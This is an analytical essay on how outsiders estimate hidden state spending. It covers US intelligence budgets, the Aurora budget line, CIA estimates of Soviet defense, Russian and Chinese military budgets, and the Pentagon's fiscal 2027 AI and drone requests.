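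The same record provides a test of estimating by subtraction. Censors had earlier revealed by mistake the fiscal 1994 request for "command, control, communications and intelligence," a broad Pentagon category. They deleted the figure, $53.5 billion, from a witness's written testimony but missed it in the oral testimony two pages earlier. FAS's *Commission on Gov't Secrecy Established* subtracted the $16.0 billion for command, control and communications, which left $37.5 billion for intelligence.

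That was much too high. The arithmetic was correct, but the fiscal 1995 record later showed that the category also included $3.2 billion for security and about $5 billion for information technology, which its name did not suggest. The same subtraction for fiscal 1995 gives $35.7 billion, a third more than the Pentagon's actual intelligence request.

### A chart with no numbers

In March 1996 a national commission on intelligence recommended publishing the total intelligence budget but keeping each agency's budget secret. Its report included a chart of the agencies' relative funding and staff, without the amounts. The chart included the Defense Mapping Agency, whose budget of $826 million and staff of about 7,400 were public. In FAS's *Intelligence Agency Budgets*, John Pike used those two numbers to work out the chart's scales.

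If the mapping agency's mark is one centimeter up the funding axis and another agency's is at four centimeters, the second agency has about $3.3 billion. Misreading the mapping agency's height by one millimeter would change every other estimate by about 10 percent. Pike found the results "generally consistent" with the federation's earlier estimates, but there were no official figures to compare them with.

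The total was easier to check. Pike put it at $28 billion, and other analysts assumed about $30 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Intelligence Budget* (2004). In October 1997, after Aftergood's organization sued under the Freedom of Information Act, George Tenet announced that the fiscal 1997 budget was $26.6 billion. The two estimates were 5 and 13 percent too high, if the budget had changed little in the year between. The figures disclosed by accident in 1994, at about $27 billion, were closer than either estimate.

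### What happened when the totals stopped

Tenet released one more total, $26.7 billion for fiscal 1998, and the next official figure came out in 2007. Until then, analysts had to work from old proportions and press reports.

In October 2004 the press widely put total intelligence spending at about $40 billion. The Congressional Research Service used that figure to estimate the national budget at $20 billion to $27 billion. The low end assumed that half of intelligence money went to the national budget, as some press accounts then reported, and the high end used the 1996 commission's share of about two-thirds.

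FAS's *Intelligence Budget Data* gives the true figure for fiscal 2005, which had just begun, as $39.8 billion. The national budget alone was therefore about as large as the press estimate for all intelligence. The government reorganized its intelligence budgets around that time, so a change in definitions might explain part of the error. But moving the Pentagon's entire joint military program into the national budget would have added only $5 billion to $7 billion, by the same estimate. The press had probably underestimated how fast spending grew after the September 11 attacks.

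Yearly disclosure has made the total easy to predict. From fiscal 2005 to fiscal 2025, the National Intelligence Program (NIP) never rose or fell by more than about 9 percent in a year, so each year's figure was a fair estimate of the next year's. The Military Intelligence Program (MIP) is less steady: it grew by 20 percent in fiscal 2018, and the 62 percent increase requested for fiscal 2027 would be far outside its past range.

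### The CIA's $14.7 billion

On August 29, 2013, The Washington Post published tables from the secret NIP request for fiscal 2013, which the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The Post held back about 90 percent of the document, but according to FAS's *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* (2013), the disclosure still "dwarfs all previous releases." The $52.6 billion total was already public, but the tables revealed the agencies' shares, including $14.7 billion for the CIA, $10.8 billion for the NSA and $10.3 billion for the NRO.

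The NSA's figure was close to what outsiders expected. In June 2013 CNN Money had reported an estimate of about $10 billion for the agency's budget, 7 percent below the request. Automatic budget cuts reduced the National Intelligence Program from $52.7 billion to $49.0 billion. If the cuts fell evenly, the NSA ended the year with almost exactly $10 billion.

The CIA's 2013 budget was much larger than earlier estimates implied. In 2004 the Congressional Research Service estimated that the CIA, the FBI and the other agencies outside the Pentagon received $5 billion to $7 billion, most of it for the CIA. Nine years of growth and the low total that the service started from explain some of the difference. The service was closer on proportions. It gave all the civilian agencies together about a quarter of the national intelligence budget, and in 2013 the CIA alone had 28 percent.

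An analyst who knew the correct total could still have badly underestimated the CIA's budget. The 1994 figures, which Congress accidentally disclosed, put the agency's share of the national intelligence budget at 19 percent. That share was accurate at the time but eighteen years out of date when the total was $52.6 billion. Applying it to that total gives about $10 billion, roughly a third too low.

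NPR's *Secret U.S. Spy Budget Revealed* (2013) overstated the growth in the CIA's share of intelligence spending, reporting a rise from 11 percent in 1994 to 28 percent. The 11 percent appears to be a share of all intelligence spending, including tactical military intelligence, while the 28 percent is a share of the national intelligence budget alone. The CIA's share of the national intelligence budget rose from 19 to 28 percent.

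The agencies' ranking by budget had also changed. The 1996 commission wrote that the NRO had the largest budget of any intelligence program, but by 2013 it was third, behind the CIA and the NSA.

The table compares these estimates with the true figures, in billions of dollars. The dates do not always match, and the comparisons between 2004 and 2013 are especially loose.

| Budget | Estimate | True figure | Error |
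|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon intelligence | 37.5 for fiscal 1994 (FAS) | 26.7 requested for fiscal 1995 | 40% high |
| Overall total | 28 in 1996 (FAS) | 26.6 for fiscal 1997 | 5% high |
| Overall total | 30 in 1996 (other analysts) | 26.6 for fiscal 1997 | 13% high |
| Overall total | 40 in 2004 (press) | about 60 for fiscal 2005, if the military part was near its 2007 level | about 33% low |
| National budget | 20–27 in 2004 (Congressional Research Service) | 39.8 for fiscal 2005 | 32–50% low |
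| CIA | under 7 in 2004 (Congressional Research Service) | 14.7 requested for fiscal 2013 | over 50% low, nine years apart |
| NSA | 10 in June 2013 (CNN Money) | 10.8 requested for fiscal 2013 | 7% low |
| NRO and NSA together | under 20 in 2004 (Congressional Research Service) | 21.1 requested for fiscal 2013 | at least 5% low, nine years apart |

Few real figures are available to check the estimates against, especially for individual agencies. The government has published about two decades of combined totals. The September 11 commission wanted each agency's total published too, but Congress required only the combined one. The modern figures for the CIA come from one accidental disclosure and one leak, and those for the NSA and the NRO come from the leak alone. A few older figures survive in legislators' private papers, where David Barrett, a professor at Villanova University, found CIA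 budget documents for fiscal 1953 and 1955 and NSA figures for fiscal 1972. With so few cases, the good estimate for the NSA is weak evidence that the next estimate of an agency's budget will be as close.

### Aurora

A wrong guess about a program's purpose can last much longer than a wrong total, which analysts can correct when the government publishes the right one. One such lasting mistake concerned a line in the Pentagon's procurement table of February 4, 1985.

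The line was number 28, "Aurora," under "Other Aircraft" in the strategic reconnaissance section. Keller and Smith transcribed the entry in *Aurora Bib. Part 1*. It listed no money for fiscal 1984 or 1985, $80.1 million for 1986 and $2,272.4 million for 1987, and gave no number of aircraft. The next two lines, for the U-2 spy plane and a newer version of it, the TR-1, did include quantities.

Reporters noticed the Aurora line within days. Wilson (1985), in *Pentagon Seeks Billions For 'Classified' Plane*, quoted an Air Force spokesman who was under orders to say only, "It's a classified program." Other Pentagon sources told Wilson that Aurora might be connected to the stealth bomber, but that most of the bomber's money was in a different secret account.

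Within a few years, many observers had settled on another explanation, that Aurora was a secret replacement for the SR-71, the Air Force's fastest spy plane. This was a reasonable guess, because the SR-71 was about twenty years old and the Aurora line was right beside the money for other spy planes. *Aurora Strategic Reconnaissance* recounts that the Air Force had begun studying a possible successor by 1979, and that several companies had worked on designs that could fly at five times the speed of sound.

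The Los Angeles Times' *Air Force Developing New Stealth Spy Plane* (January 1988) reported, citing defense industry sources, that Lockheed would build the plane and that it would fly at nearly 3,800 miles an hour and above 100,000 feet. The article also mentioned the Aurora budget line, which it said many people believed had been for a new spy plane.

The story also drew on Lockheed's finances. Wall Street analysts had calculated that its aircraft group would have more than $1.1 billion in 1988 that they could not match to any known program. Employment at Lockheed's factories in Burbank, California, remained high while orders for its known aircraft fell. One analyst, David Smith, thought the money was probably for the spy plane. Another, Suzanne Patrick, said only that it was going to unspecified stealth programs.

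People then linked other evidence to the rumor, including unexplained booms over Los Angeles, sightings of triangular aircraft and photographs of odd vapor trails. There were also reports of other exotic aircraft. In December 1990 Aviation Week described a possible hypersonic bomber carrying several nuclear warheads. Day pointed out in *Six blind men in a zoo* that sixteen years later nobody had declassified, seen or photographed such a plane.

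Ben Rich, who had run the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret aircraft division, explained the name Aurora in a 1994 memoir. He wrote that Buz Carpenter, a young colonel in the Pentagon office for secret Air Force programs, had "arbitrarily assigned" it to the money for the competition to build the B-2 stealth bomber. The name got out during congressional hearings, and the press connected it with a hypersonic aircraft. Rich wrote that the aircraft "simply does not exist," and expected few reporters to believe him. *The story of the Aurora codename*, a defense forum post by Masquerader, reproduces the passage.

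Part of this account cannot be right, because Northrop won the B-2 competition in 1981 and the Air Force would not have needed $2.3 billion for that competition in fiscal 1987. Masquerader cites a later history by Peter Merlin, who wrote that the money was for the bomber's test facilities, radar and factories. That explanation fits the dates and the amount better, and it agrees with what Wilson's sources said in the first week. Rich might have denied that a secret aircraft existed even if it did, so better evidence against one is that no such plane has come to light in the four decades since the line appeared.

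The analysts were right that the Air Force wanted $2.3 billion for something secret. They may well have been right about Lockheed's unexplained income too, since the company was secretly building the F-117 at the time, although one analyst doubted that the F-117 could account for all of it. The mistake was to treat the budget line, its position on the page and Lockheed's accounts as evidence of a single aircraft. Patrick's vaguer conclusion has held up better than Smith's.

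### Small projects in a large budget

Aurora was large enough to stand out, but many secret technology projects are not. In January 2014 the Post reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA was trying to build a quantum computer that could break most encryption. According to DW's *NSA building super computer* (2014), the work was part of a $79.7 million research program called "Penetrating Hard Targets." That sum is equal to 0.7 percent of the NSA's fiscal 2013 budget request and 0.15 percent of the request for the whole NIP, and quantum computing received only part of it.

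The NSA's research on language technology was smaller still. The Intercept's *Black Budget* (2015) reproduces the pages justifying it to Congress. The agency requested $29.4 million for fiscal 2013 to work on speech-to-text, machine translation and searching intercepted communications. The project had eight civilian employees, whose pay and benefits came to about $1.1 million. Contract services made up about $26.8 million, or 91 percent, of the request.

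An estimate based on staff can be far too low. At $200,000 a person, eight employees imply a budget of at least $1.6 million. That minimum is correct, but the project's real budget was eighteen times as large.

The published totals would not have helped either. The government rounds the NIP to the nearest $100 million, so doubling the language project's budget might not have changed the published figure. Canceling both programs would have lowered the total by about $100 million, but it often changes by several billion dollars a year.

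## How is hidden spending estimated where little is published?

Estimates of the American black budget start from hundreds of pages of published tables. The Soviet Union published only one figure for defense each year, about 17 billion rubles in the mid-1970s, and the CIA regarded it as false. Russia today publishes a total for defense but hides most of what is in it. China's published total leaves out part of its military spending, and Beijing gives few details about what the total includes.

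### Counting Soviet weapons

The CIA estimated Soviet military spending with the building-block method, which did not use the Soviet defense budget. Analysts counted what the Soviet military built and operated each year, including tanks, submarines and divisions of troops, largely from satellite photographs and intercepted signals. They then priced each item and added up the results. According to *Russian Military Budget Expenditures*, only the CIA used this method, because it required so much data.

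Prices were harder to find than weapons because satellite photographs didn't show them. For many weapons, the analysts estimated what an American manufacturer would charge for the same thing and converted the dollars into rubles, using the few Soviet prices they knew. The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) put Soviet spending on the military, nuclear and space programs at 21 to 23 billion rubles or more for 1968, or about $60 billion. The conversion rate varied with the equipment. The CIA priced Moscow's missile defenses at 100 million rubles, or $165 million ($1.65 to the ruble), and interceptor aircraft at 300 million rubles, or $720 million ($2.40 to the ruble).

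An invented example shows how much an estimate of military spending depends on the prices used. Suppose analysts count 1,000 tanks and 200 fighter planes built in a year, and 500,000 soldiers in service. They believe that a tank costs 200,000 rubles, a fighter 2 million and a soldier 1,000 a year. Then they obtain the real Soviet prices, which are 500,000 rubles for a tank and 5 million for a fighter. In the United States, the same tank would cost $600,000, the fighter $8 million and the soldier $10,000 a year. The table gives the totals in millions.

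| Item | Number | First ruble estimate | Revised ruble estimate | Dollar estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,000 | 200 | 500 | 600 |
| Fighters | 200 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Soldiers | 500,000 | 500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,100** | **2,000** | **7,200** |

The ruble estimate rises by 82 percent, although the army has gained no tanks. The dollar estimate stays the same because it uses American prices throughout.

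### The 1976 revision

In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of what Soviet defense cost in rubles, which raised defense's estimated share of Soviet gross national product from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. At least one Pentagon official had argued the year before that the true share was between 10 and 20 percent.

The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* (1977) gives the new figures as 40 to 45 billion rubles in 1970 and 52 to 57 billion in 1976, in constant prices. At the same document's growth rate of 4 to 5 percent a year, the estimate in Helms's notes would have reached about 25 billion rubles at most by 1970.

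When the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet defense spending, it attributed about nine-tenths of the increase to new evidence on Soviet prices and the rest to finding more weapons or activity. The largest errors were in the cost of equipment and construction. In 1974 William Colby, then the CIA's director, had told a congressional subcommittee that these took about 20 percent of Soviet defense spending in 1972. After the revision, the CIA put their share at about 40 percent. Because the total had also doubled, the estimate for equipment and construction had roughly quadrupled.

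The revision showed that Soviet factories were less efficient than the CIA had thought, and that the country was using more of its resources to arm itself. It did not show that the Soviet military was stronger, because a higher production cost does not make a weapon more powerful.

Dollar estimates measured what the Soviet defense effort would have cost at American prices. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76* put that cost at about $120 billion in 1976, a third more than the United States spent. The CIA warned that such figures "do not measure actual Soviet expenditures for defense." Pricing Soviet conscripts at American pay rates made a large, cheap army look very expensive. In the invented example, soldiers account for a quarter of the revised ruble total but 69 percent of the dollar total.

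### Verdicts on the CIA's estimates

Some critics thought the CIA's estimates were still too low. William Lee, a former CIA analyst, took the Soviet Union's total output of machinery, subtracted what civilians appeared to use, and counted the rest as weapons. The economist Steven Rosefielde argued in *False Science* that the CIA's prices missed improvements in the quality of Soviet weapons. But Franklyn Holzman, an economist at Tufts University, thought the agency exaggerated Soviet spending, partly because dollar prices inflated the cost of Soviet manpower.

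Becker (1980), in *CIA estimates of Soviet military expenditure*, traced the controversy over the estimates to Soviet secrecy, technical difficulties and the CIA's reluctance to reveal its sources. The estimates also mattered politically because they influenced how much the United States spent on its own forces.

In the 1980s the CIA also corrected its estimate of growth, concluding that Soviet spending had grown more slowly from 1976 to 1982 than in the late 1960s and early 1970s. *Soviet defense spending* (Firth and Noren, 1998), written by two former CIA analysts, is the most detailed defense of the agency's work.

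In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would spend 77.3 billion rubles on defense that year, almost four times the figure published for 1988. The new figure was about 9 percent of GNP, while the CIA estimated 15 to 17 percent. The Soviet government never supplied a figure that settled the disagreement. Its officials may not have known the true cost themselves, because the state set the prices of weapons and subsidized the factories that made them.

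The CIA was probably right that the published budget was far too low, and it counted large weapons much more accurately than it priced them. But the 1976 revision is a strong reason to doubt the method's totals. The agency had been wrong by a factor of about two for years, and more careful counting would not have revealed the mistake.

### Subtraction in Russia

Analysts of Russia can use the residual method, much as Harrison did with the Pentagon's accounts. In *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Cooper (2026) starts with a 20-page summary for the public, which the Finance Ministry publishes at the end of December. The summary gives a total for each of the budget's 14 chapters, including "National defence." From each total, Cooper subtracts the chapter's open items, which are listed in the budget law. The figures below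 are for 2026, in billions of rubles.

| "National defence," 2026 | Billion rubles |
|---|---|
| Published total | 12,121.0 |
| Armed forces | 2,626.9 |
| Reserve training | 19.6 |
| International obligations | 2.3 |
| Applied defense research | 26.2 |
| Other | 259.4 |
| **Sum of open items** | **2,934.4** |
| **Secret remainder** | **9,186.6** |

About 76 percent of the chapter is secret. It has a heading for the nuclear weapons complex but no published spending under it, so any warhead funding in the chapter is in the secret part.

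Cooper then adds military spending from other chapters, such as soldiers' pensions, housing and hospitals, which brings the planned total for 2026 to 14.9 trillion rubles. Looking only at the defense chapter would overstate the cut in military spending between the 2025 and 2026 budgets. That chapter's total fell by 1.45 trillion rubles, but secret spending in the "Social policy" chapter, which Cooper considers clearly military, rose from 242 billion to 594 billion, offsetting about a quarter of the decrease.

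Cooper estimated Russia's military spending in 2025 at 7.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Defense Minister Andrei Belousov's statement that his ministry had spent 7.3 percent supports this estimate. SIPRI's figures are not an independent check, because SIPRI relies on Cooper's research for Russia.

### Russia's secret share since 2022

The Russian government has published less since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Korsunskaya and Bryanski, writing for Reuters, report that in May 2022 it stopped releasing data on how it was carrying out the budget, to protect the economy from sanctions. The economist Janis Kluge uses the official data that still come out for an interactive database of spending by ministry, program and chapter, introduced in *Russian Budget Monitor* (Kluge 2026).

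Large gaps remain. Before the war, Cooper could calculate the budget of the secret agency that protects Russia's leaders by subtracting the emergency ministry's spending from a published subtotal, but he no longer can. The Moscow Times article *War Spending Pushes Russia’s Classified Budget Outlays to Post-Soviet High* (2026) reports that the Gaidar Institute, a Moscow research group, had to rely on "fragmentary information" for its estimates.

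The table shows the secret share of all federal spending, including civilian spending. The draft figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Nearly 40% of Russian budget earmarked for military and police* (2025). The figure for early 2026 comes from Kluge's *Russian military spending surges by 30% in early 2026* (2026).

| Year | Secret share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15.1% | Spending, Gaidar Institute |
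| 2023 | 22.6% | Spending, Gaidar Institute |
| 2024 | 24.9% | Spending, Gaidar Institute |
| 2025 | 31.5% | Draft budget, Novaya Gazeta Europe |
| 2025 | 29.2% | Budget law, calculated from Cooper |
| 2025 | 28.6% | Spending, Gaidar Institute |
| 2026 | 28.8% | Draft budget, Novaya Gazeta Europe |
| January–March 2026 | 38.2% | Spending, Kluge |

Estimates of secret spending, even for past years, depend on which figure for open spending an analyst uses. The Gaidar Institute put Russia's open spending in 2025 at 30.6 trillion rubles out of a total of 42.9 trillion, which leaves 28.6 percent secret. Official documents put open spending at about 31.6 trillion, which lowers the secret share to 26 percent.

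Timing may also explain part of the jump in early 2026. Classified spending was surprisingly low at the end of 2025, and Kluge suspects that the Finance Ministry moved payments into the new year to meet its deficit target. The government may also have paid arms makers earlier than usual.

Russia's 2027 budget, which President Putin signed on November 30, 2026, allocates a record 17.1 trillion rubles to the military, according to Meduza's *Putin signs Russia’s 2027–2029 budget, which allocates a record 17.1 trillion rubles* (2026). The article does not give the secret share, but 2026 figures allow a rough projection. If 76 percent of the military money is secret, as in 2026, that comes to about 13 trillion rubles. Secret items in other chapters of the 2026 draft totaled roughly 2.7 trillion rubles. If they stay the same, nearly 16 trillion of about 48 trillion rubles would be secret, or about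 a third of the budget.

That projection rests on a plan, and recent plans have been poor guides to spending. Belkin (2026), in *Butter melted down into guns*, reports that open defense spending reached 4.34 trillion rubles in 2025, compared with nearly 3 trillion in the draft budget. He writes that final accounts become available only the following autumn. The government planned to cut military spending in 2026, but it rose by 30 percent in the first half of the year, to 10.7 trillion rubles, according to Kluge (2026), in *Russian military spending soars, upending the Kremlin’s budget plans*.

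The residual method also misses state spending outside the federal budget. The Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2025), notes that regional budgets and off-budget funds cover a significant part of the war's costs. Cooper reports that the regions spent about 0.5 trillion rubles in 2025 on payments to new recruits and another 0.5 trillion on compensation for the wounded and the families of the dead. Volunteers and soldiers' families have supplied many of the cars and motorcycles used at the front.

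Germany's foreign intelligence service thinks the gap is much larger. According to Defence24, the service estimates that Russia's actual military spending may be up to 66 percent above the official figures and may have reached $282 billion in 2025, compared with SIPRI's figure of $187 billion. The service hasn't published enough of its method for outsiders to check the estimate, so it is weak evidence for any particular higher number, though it is still a reason to treat Cooper's totals as minimums.

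### What China's defense budget leaves out

China announced a 2022 defense budget of 1.45 trillion yuan, which was about $229 billion at the exchange rate at the time and about $215 billion at the average rate for the year.

The announced budget omits several things that most Western definitions count as military:

- the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force
- the coast guard
- some payments to retired and demobilized soldiers
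- much military research and development
- some construction and local government support for bases and recruitment

Some of this money appears in other published Chinese budgets, so "hidden" often just means listed elsewhere. Research spending is the hardest to find, and analysts have to estimate much of it.

SIPRI estimates China's military spending by adding items left out of the official defence budget and converting the total at the market exchange rate. Its estimate for 2022 was $292 billion. Closer study can lower these estimates. In *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure* (2021), Nan Tian and Fei Su of SIPRI cut its 2019 figure from $261 billion to $240 billion because some of the added items were smaller than SIPRI had assumed or no longer existed.

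The US Defense Department's December 2024 report on China's military gives a higher estimate. It says China spent 40 to 90 percent more than it announced, for a total of about $330 billion to $450 billion in 2024. The wide range suggests that the department can confirm little about the items missing from the announced budget.

Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research group, reached a much larger figure in *Keeping Up with the Pacing Threat* (2024). She estimated the buying power of China's 2022 military budget at $711 billion, nearly as much as the American military budget that year. Senator Dan Sullivan said in 2023 that American intelligence agencies put the figure at about $700 billion.

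Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham disputed such claims in *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024). Their own estimate, which also allows for missing items and lower Chinese prices, is about $470 billion for 2024. The gap between this and Eaglen's $711 billion is wider than it first appears, because her estimate is for 2022. If it had grown by 7.2 percent a year, as China's official budget did in 2023 and 2024, it would have reached about $817 billion by 2024.

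### Hidden money or lower prices?

Eaglen's figure is much higher than SIPRI's mostly because she converts yuan into dollars differently. At the market exchange rate, a Chinese soldier's pay converts to much less than an American soldier's. An analyst comparing armies may therefore estimate what the same soldiers, fuel and ships would cost in the United States. The economist Peter Robertson has built price indexes for this purpose, with separate prices for personnel, operations and equipment.

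The choice of prices can greatly change the estimate. According to a 2019 defense white paper, 31 percent of China's 2017 defense spending went to personnel, 28 percent to training and maintenance, and 41 percent to equipment. Applied to $229 billion, those shares give $71 billion, $64 billion and $94 billion. If the American equivalents cost four times as much for personnel, 1.7 times as much for training and maintenance, and 1.3 times as much for equipment, the same budget is worth $515 billion, with no hidden spending added. If personnel cost only twice as much, it is worth $373 billion. Changing the personnel assumption alone moves the total by $142 billion, more than SIPRI adds for all missing items combined.

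Eaglen's estimate of China's 2022 military spending is $482 billion higher than the announced budget. The table gives a rough breakdown of this gap. It first adds hidden items at the market exchange rate, using other analysts' percentages, then attributes the rest to price differences. SIPRI's figure is about 35 percent above the official budget when both are in yuan.

| Assumed size of hidden items | Hidden items | Price conversion | Hidden items' share of the gap |
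|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (SIPRI) | $80 billion | $402 billion | 17% |
| 40% (Defense Department, low) | $92 billion | $390 billion | 19% |
| 90% (Defense Department, high) | $206 billion | $276 billion | 43% |

Price conversion accounts for more than half of the gap in every case, and for about four-fifths using the lower estimates of hidden spending. Eaglen may have assumed more hidden spending than the Defense Department did, which would reduce the share due to price conversion.

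Converting prices is a reasonable way to judge how large a force China can afford, but it doesn't measure how much money Beijing conceals. Describing the whole difference between $229 billion and $711 billion as secret spending would therefore be a mistake, like reading higher ruble prices in 1976 as evidence of more Soviet tanks.

Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham also object to comparing a broad Chinese total with a narrow American one. An analyst who adds veterans' payments and the coast guard to China's total should add them to the American total too, along with the nuclear weapons work in the Energy Department's budget. On that basis they put American spending at about $1.3 trillion in 2024, which makes China's a little over a third of it. This comparison is fairer, whatever the exact Chinese figure, because it counts the same things on both sides.

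### Estimating secret research

Technology projects are harder to estimate than armies because research produces few things that an analyst can count. Even the CIA had to rely on the Soviet Union's published science budget. According to Helms's notes, that budget "probably covers the bulk" of research for defense and space, but it mixed civilian and military work, so it gave only a loose upper limit on the military part.

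Part of Russia's state program for basic science is devoted to defense and security. Its budget is secret, and Cooper writes that there is "no indirect means of establishing its value." He guesses 40 to 60 billion rubles a year, or about $500 million to $750 million, because the program's other parts average around 40 billion. Subtraction gives only an upper limit, because the 217 billion rubles (about $2.7 billion) of secret spending in the budget chapter that contains the research in 2025 also paid for strategic reserves and perhaps other things.

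The ceiling is only as reliable as the published total. Subtracting open items from the Soviet Union's published total of 17 billion rubles would have given a precise but worthless answer. If Russia stopped publishing a total for each budget chapter, analysts could no longer calculate the secret part of its defense budget, even if it still published every open item.

Analysts can estimate a project's spending by counting its large buildings or machines if outsiders can see and price them. This works for a shipyard or a row of missile silos, but not for a team of mathematicians in an ordinary office. Analysts also have to choose prices that fit the purchase. Chinese engineers may earn much less than American ones, so converting their pay at the market exchange rate understates how much work it buys. Imported computer chips cost roughly the same everywhere, so multiplying their price by a ratio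 meant for soldiers' pay would overstate spending by billions of dollars.

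## What do public records show, and miss, about state spending on AI?

The American government publishes many figures on its AI spending, but they can differ tenfold for a single program. China's government publishes fewer, and the largest are for investment funds that may take a decade or more to pay out. Neither government publishes a total covering its civilian, military and intelligence spending on AI.

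### The Pentagon's request for fiscal 2027

For fiscal 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress for $1.8 billion for AI. For fiscal 2027 it has requested $58.5 billion, though that figure also covers a network linking the sensors and commanders of all the services. The table gives the breakdown from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book*, in billions of dollars.

| Purpose | Request |
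|---|---|
| Government-owned AI computing | 46.0 |
| Adding AI to existing equipment, software and office work | 6.8 |
| Maven Smart System and Joint Fires Network (battle-management software) | 2.3 |
| Research and development on AI | 2.2 |
| Not itemized | 1.2 |
| **Total** | **58.5** |

Almost four-fifths of the money requested would go to computing infrastructure, and less than 4 percent to research on AI itself. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) criticizes the military for buying its AI chips piecemeal, in clusters that do not connect. It calls for government-owned infrastructure, with regional computing centers at home and abroad and smaller units in containers for use in the field. The plan also mentions a "strategic training core," which suggests that the Pentagon wants to train models as well as run them.

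The $46.0 billion would cover several years, and Congress may never provide it. It depends on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that by July senior Republican appropriators had discouraged hopes of another such bill. Its prospects were still uncertain when the House Appropriations Committee approved its regular defense bill by 34 votes to 27, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Approve $1.07 Trillion FY '27 Defense Bill Amid Reconciliation Uncertainty*. Without the reconciliation money, at most $12.5 billion of the AI request would remain.

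The Department of War also wants $2.4 billion in reconciliation money for "AI-Enabled Deterrence." The department says publicly that the money will "accelerate disruptive capabilities" and that the details are classified. An analyst who added up the budget lines labeled "Classified Programs" would miss this money, because those lines contain only funds from the yearly appropriations bills. It is unclear whether the $2.4 billion is part of the $58.5 billion. It is too large to fit in the $1.2 billion that the department did not itemize, but it could be part of one of the broader entries.

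### One program, three prices

Published sources give at least three different costs for the Pentagon's computing program. The department's own summaries give $46.0 billion. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026), citing the news site DefenseScoop, gives $29.5 billion for what officials call the AI Arsenal initiative. Defence Blog, a military news site, gives $4.2 billion, based on a line in the Pentagon's procurement table.

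None of these publications explains how the three figures fit together. The smallest is the easiest to account for, because the procurement table lists only purchases, and money for research, construction and running costs would be in other tables. The line had no funding in fiscal 2025 or 2026, and the table does not break it into smaller projects or name the agency that would spend it. Someone who found only that line would have put the program at less than a tenth of the department's figure.

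Drones cause a similar problem. The Department of War lists $53.6 billion for an initiative called Drone Dominance and $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Because $39.2 billion is in both, the total is $68.4 billion, not $107.6 billion. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports $54.6 billion for the office that runs the drone program, up from $225.9 million the year before. The $54.6 billion appears to be the Drone Dominance money plus $1 billion from the regular budget.

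The Pentagon first published a figure for autonomous systems in its fiscal 2026 budget request, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. It requested $13.4 billion, about 90 percent of it for vehicles, mostly aircraft. Without the $39.2 billion of Drone Dominance money, the fiscal 2027 figure is $14.8 billion, only 10 percent more than the year before. Neither year's figure measures AI spending well, because both include drones that a person steers by remote control.

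### AI inside other programs

Few military purchases consist only of AI. A new targeting system may include a radar, a truck, a radio and software that recognizes tanks, and the budget lists one price for all of it. An analyst can defensibly count the whole price, guess at the software's share, or leave the system out, and these choices lead to very different totals.

Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, shows how widely the Pentagon scatters its funding for autonomy. A search of its budget papers for "autonomy," "autonomous" and "remotely operated" found 62 procurement documents and 286 others. The average is about $39 million a line, too little to attract much attention in a budget of this size.

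Spending on software is even harder to track. Lackey explains that military commands buy most of their AI software with operations and maintenance money, the same accounts that pay for fuel and training. A command could cancel an exercise and spend the money on AI software, and the published total for the account would stay the same. Lackey's company, which sells such software and would benefit from the change, wants Congress to create a separate budget line for it. That line would also make the spending easier to count.

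The Pentagon has had trouble counting its own spending on AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2022 that the department had identified at least 685 AI projects. The inventory left out classified work, and the GAO found that the department had no full plan for completing the inventory. In June 2023 the GAO reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. That December it found that the department had not defined which employees counted as AI workers, so nobody could use a headcount to estimate a minimum AI budget.

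These audits are several years old, and the department has since reorganized its AI offices more than once. But they are good evidence that some of the information is missing because no official has worked out a total, not because it was secret.

### Contract ceilings

Contracts can reveal spending that vague budget titles obscure, because the public spending database names the buyer and the seller. A group of researchers has published counts of federal AI contracts since 2022. For the latest count, Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, they searched for new contracts with "AI" in the description.

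The results, as given by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, depend heavily on which column one reads:

| | 2024 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money obligated | $675 million | $7.2 billion | 966% |
| Potential value | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion | 1,912% |

Potential value is the most the government could spend if it used every option in every contract. The obligated amount is what it has legally committed so far, which in 2026 was about 8 percent of the potential value. In June 2025, the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract with a $200 million ceiling and committed about $2 million at signing. Companies like to announce the ceiling, and so do officials who want to look ambitious, but the government may never spend that much.

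The Defense Department held 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and 98.9 percent of the potential value. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) lists $197 million for the Department of Commerce, $138 million for Health and Human Services, $45 million for NASA and $110,000 for the National Archives.

Even Denford and colleagues, who made the count, mixed up the potential value of contracts and the money obligated in their June 2026 article. They write that obligated money rose by 966 percent from $355 million, but a rise from $355 million to $7.2 billion would be more than 1,900 percent. In an earlier Brookings study, $355 million was the potential value of contracts in the first count, and $675 million was the obligated amount in the second. The 966 percent figure fits a rise from $675 million.

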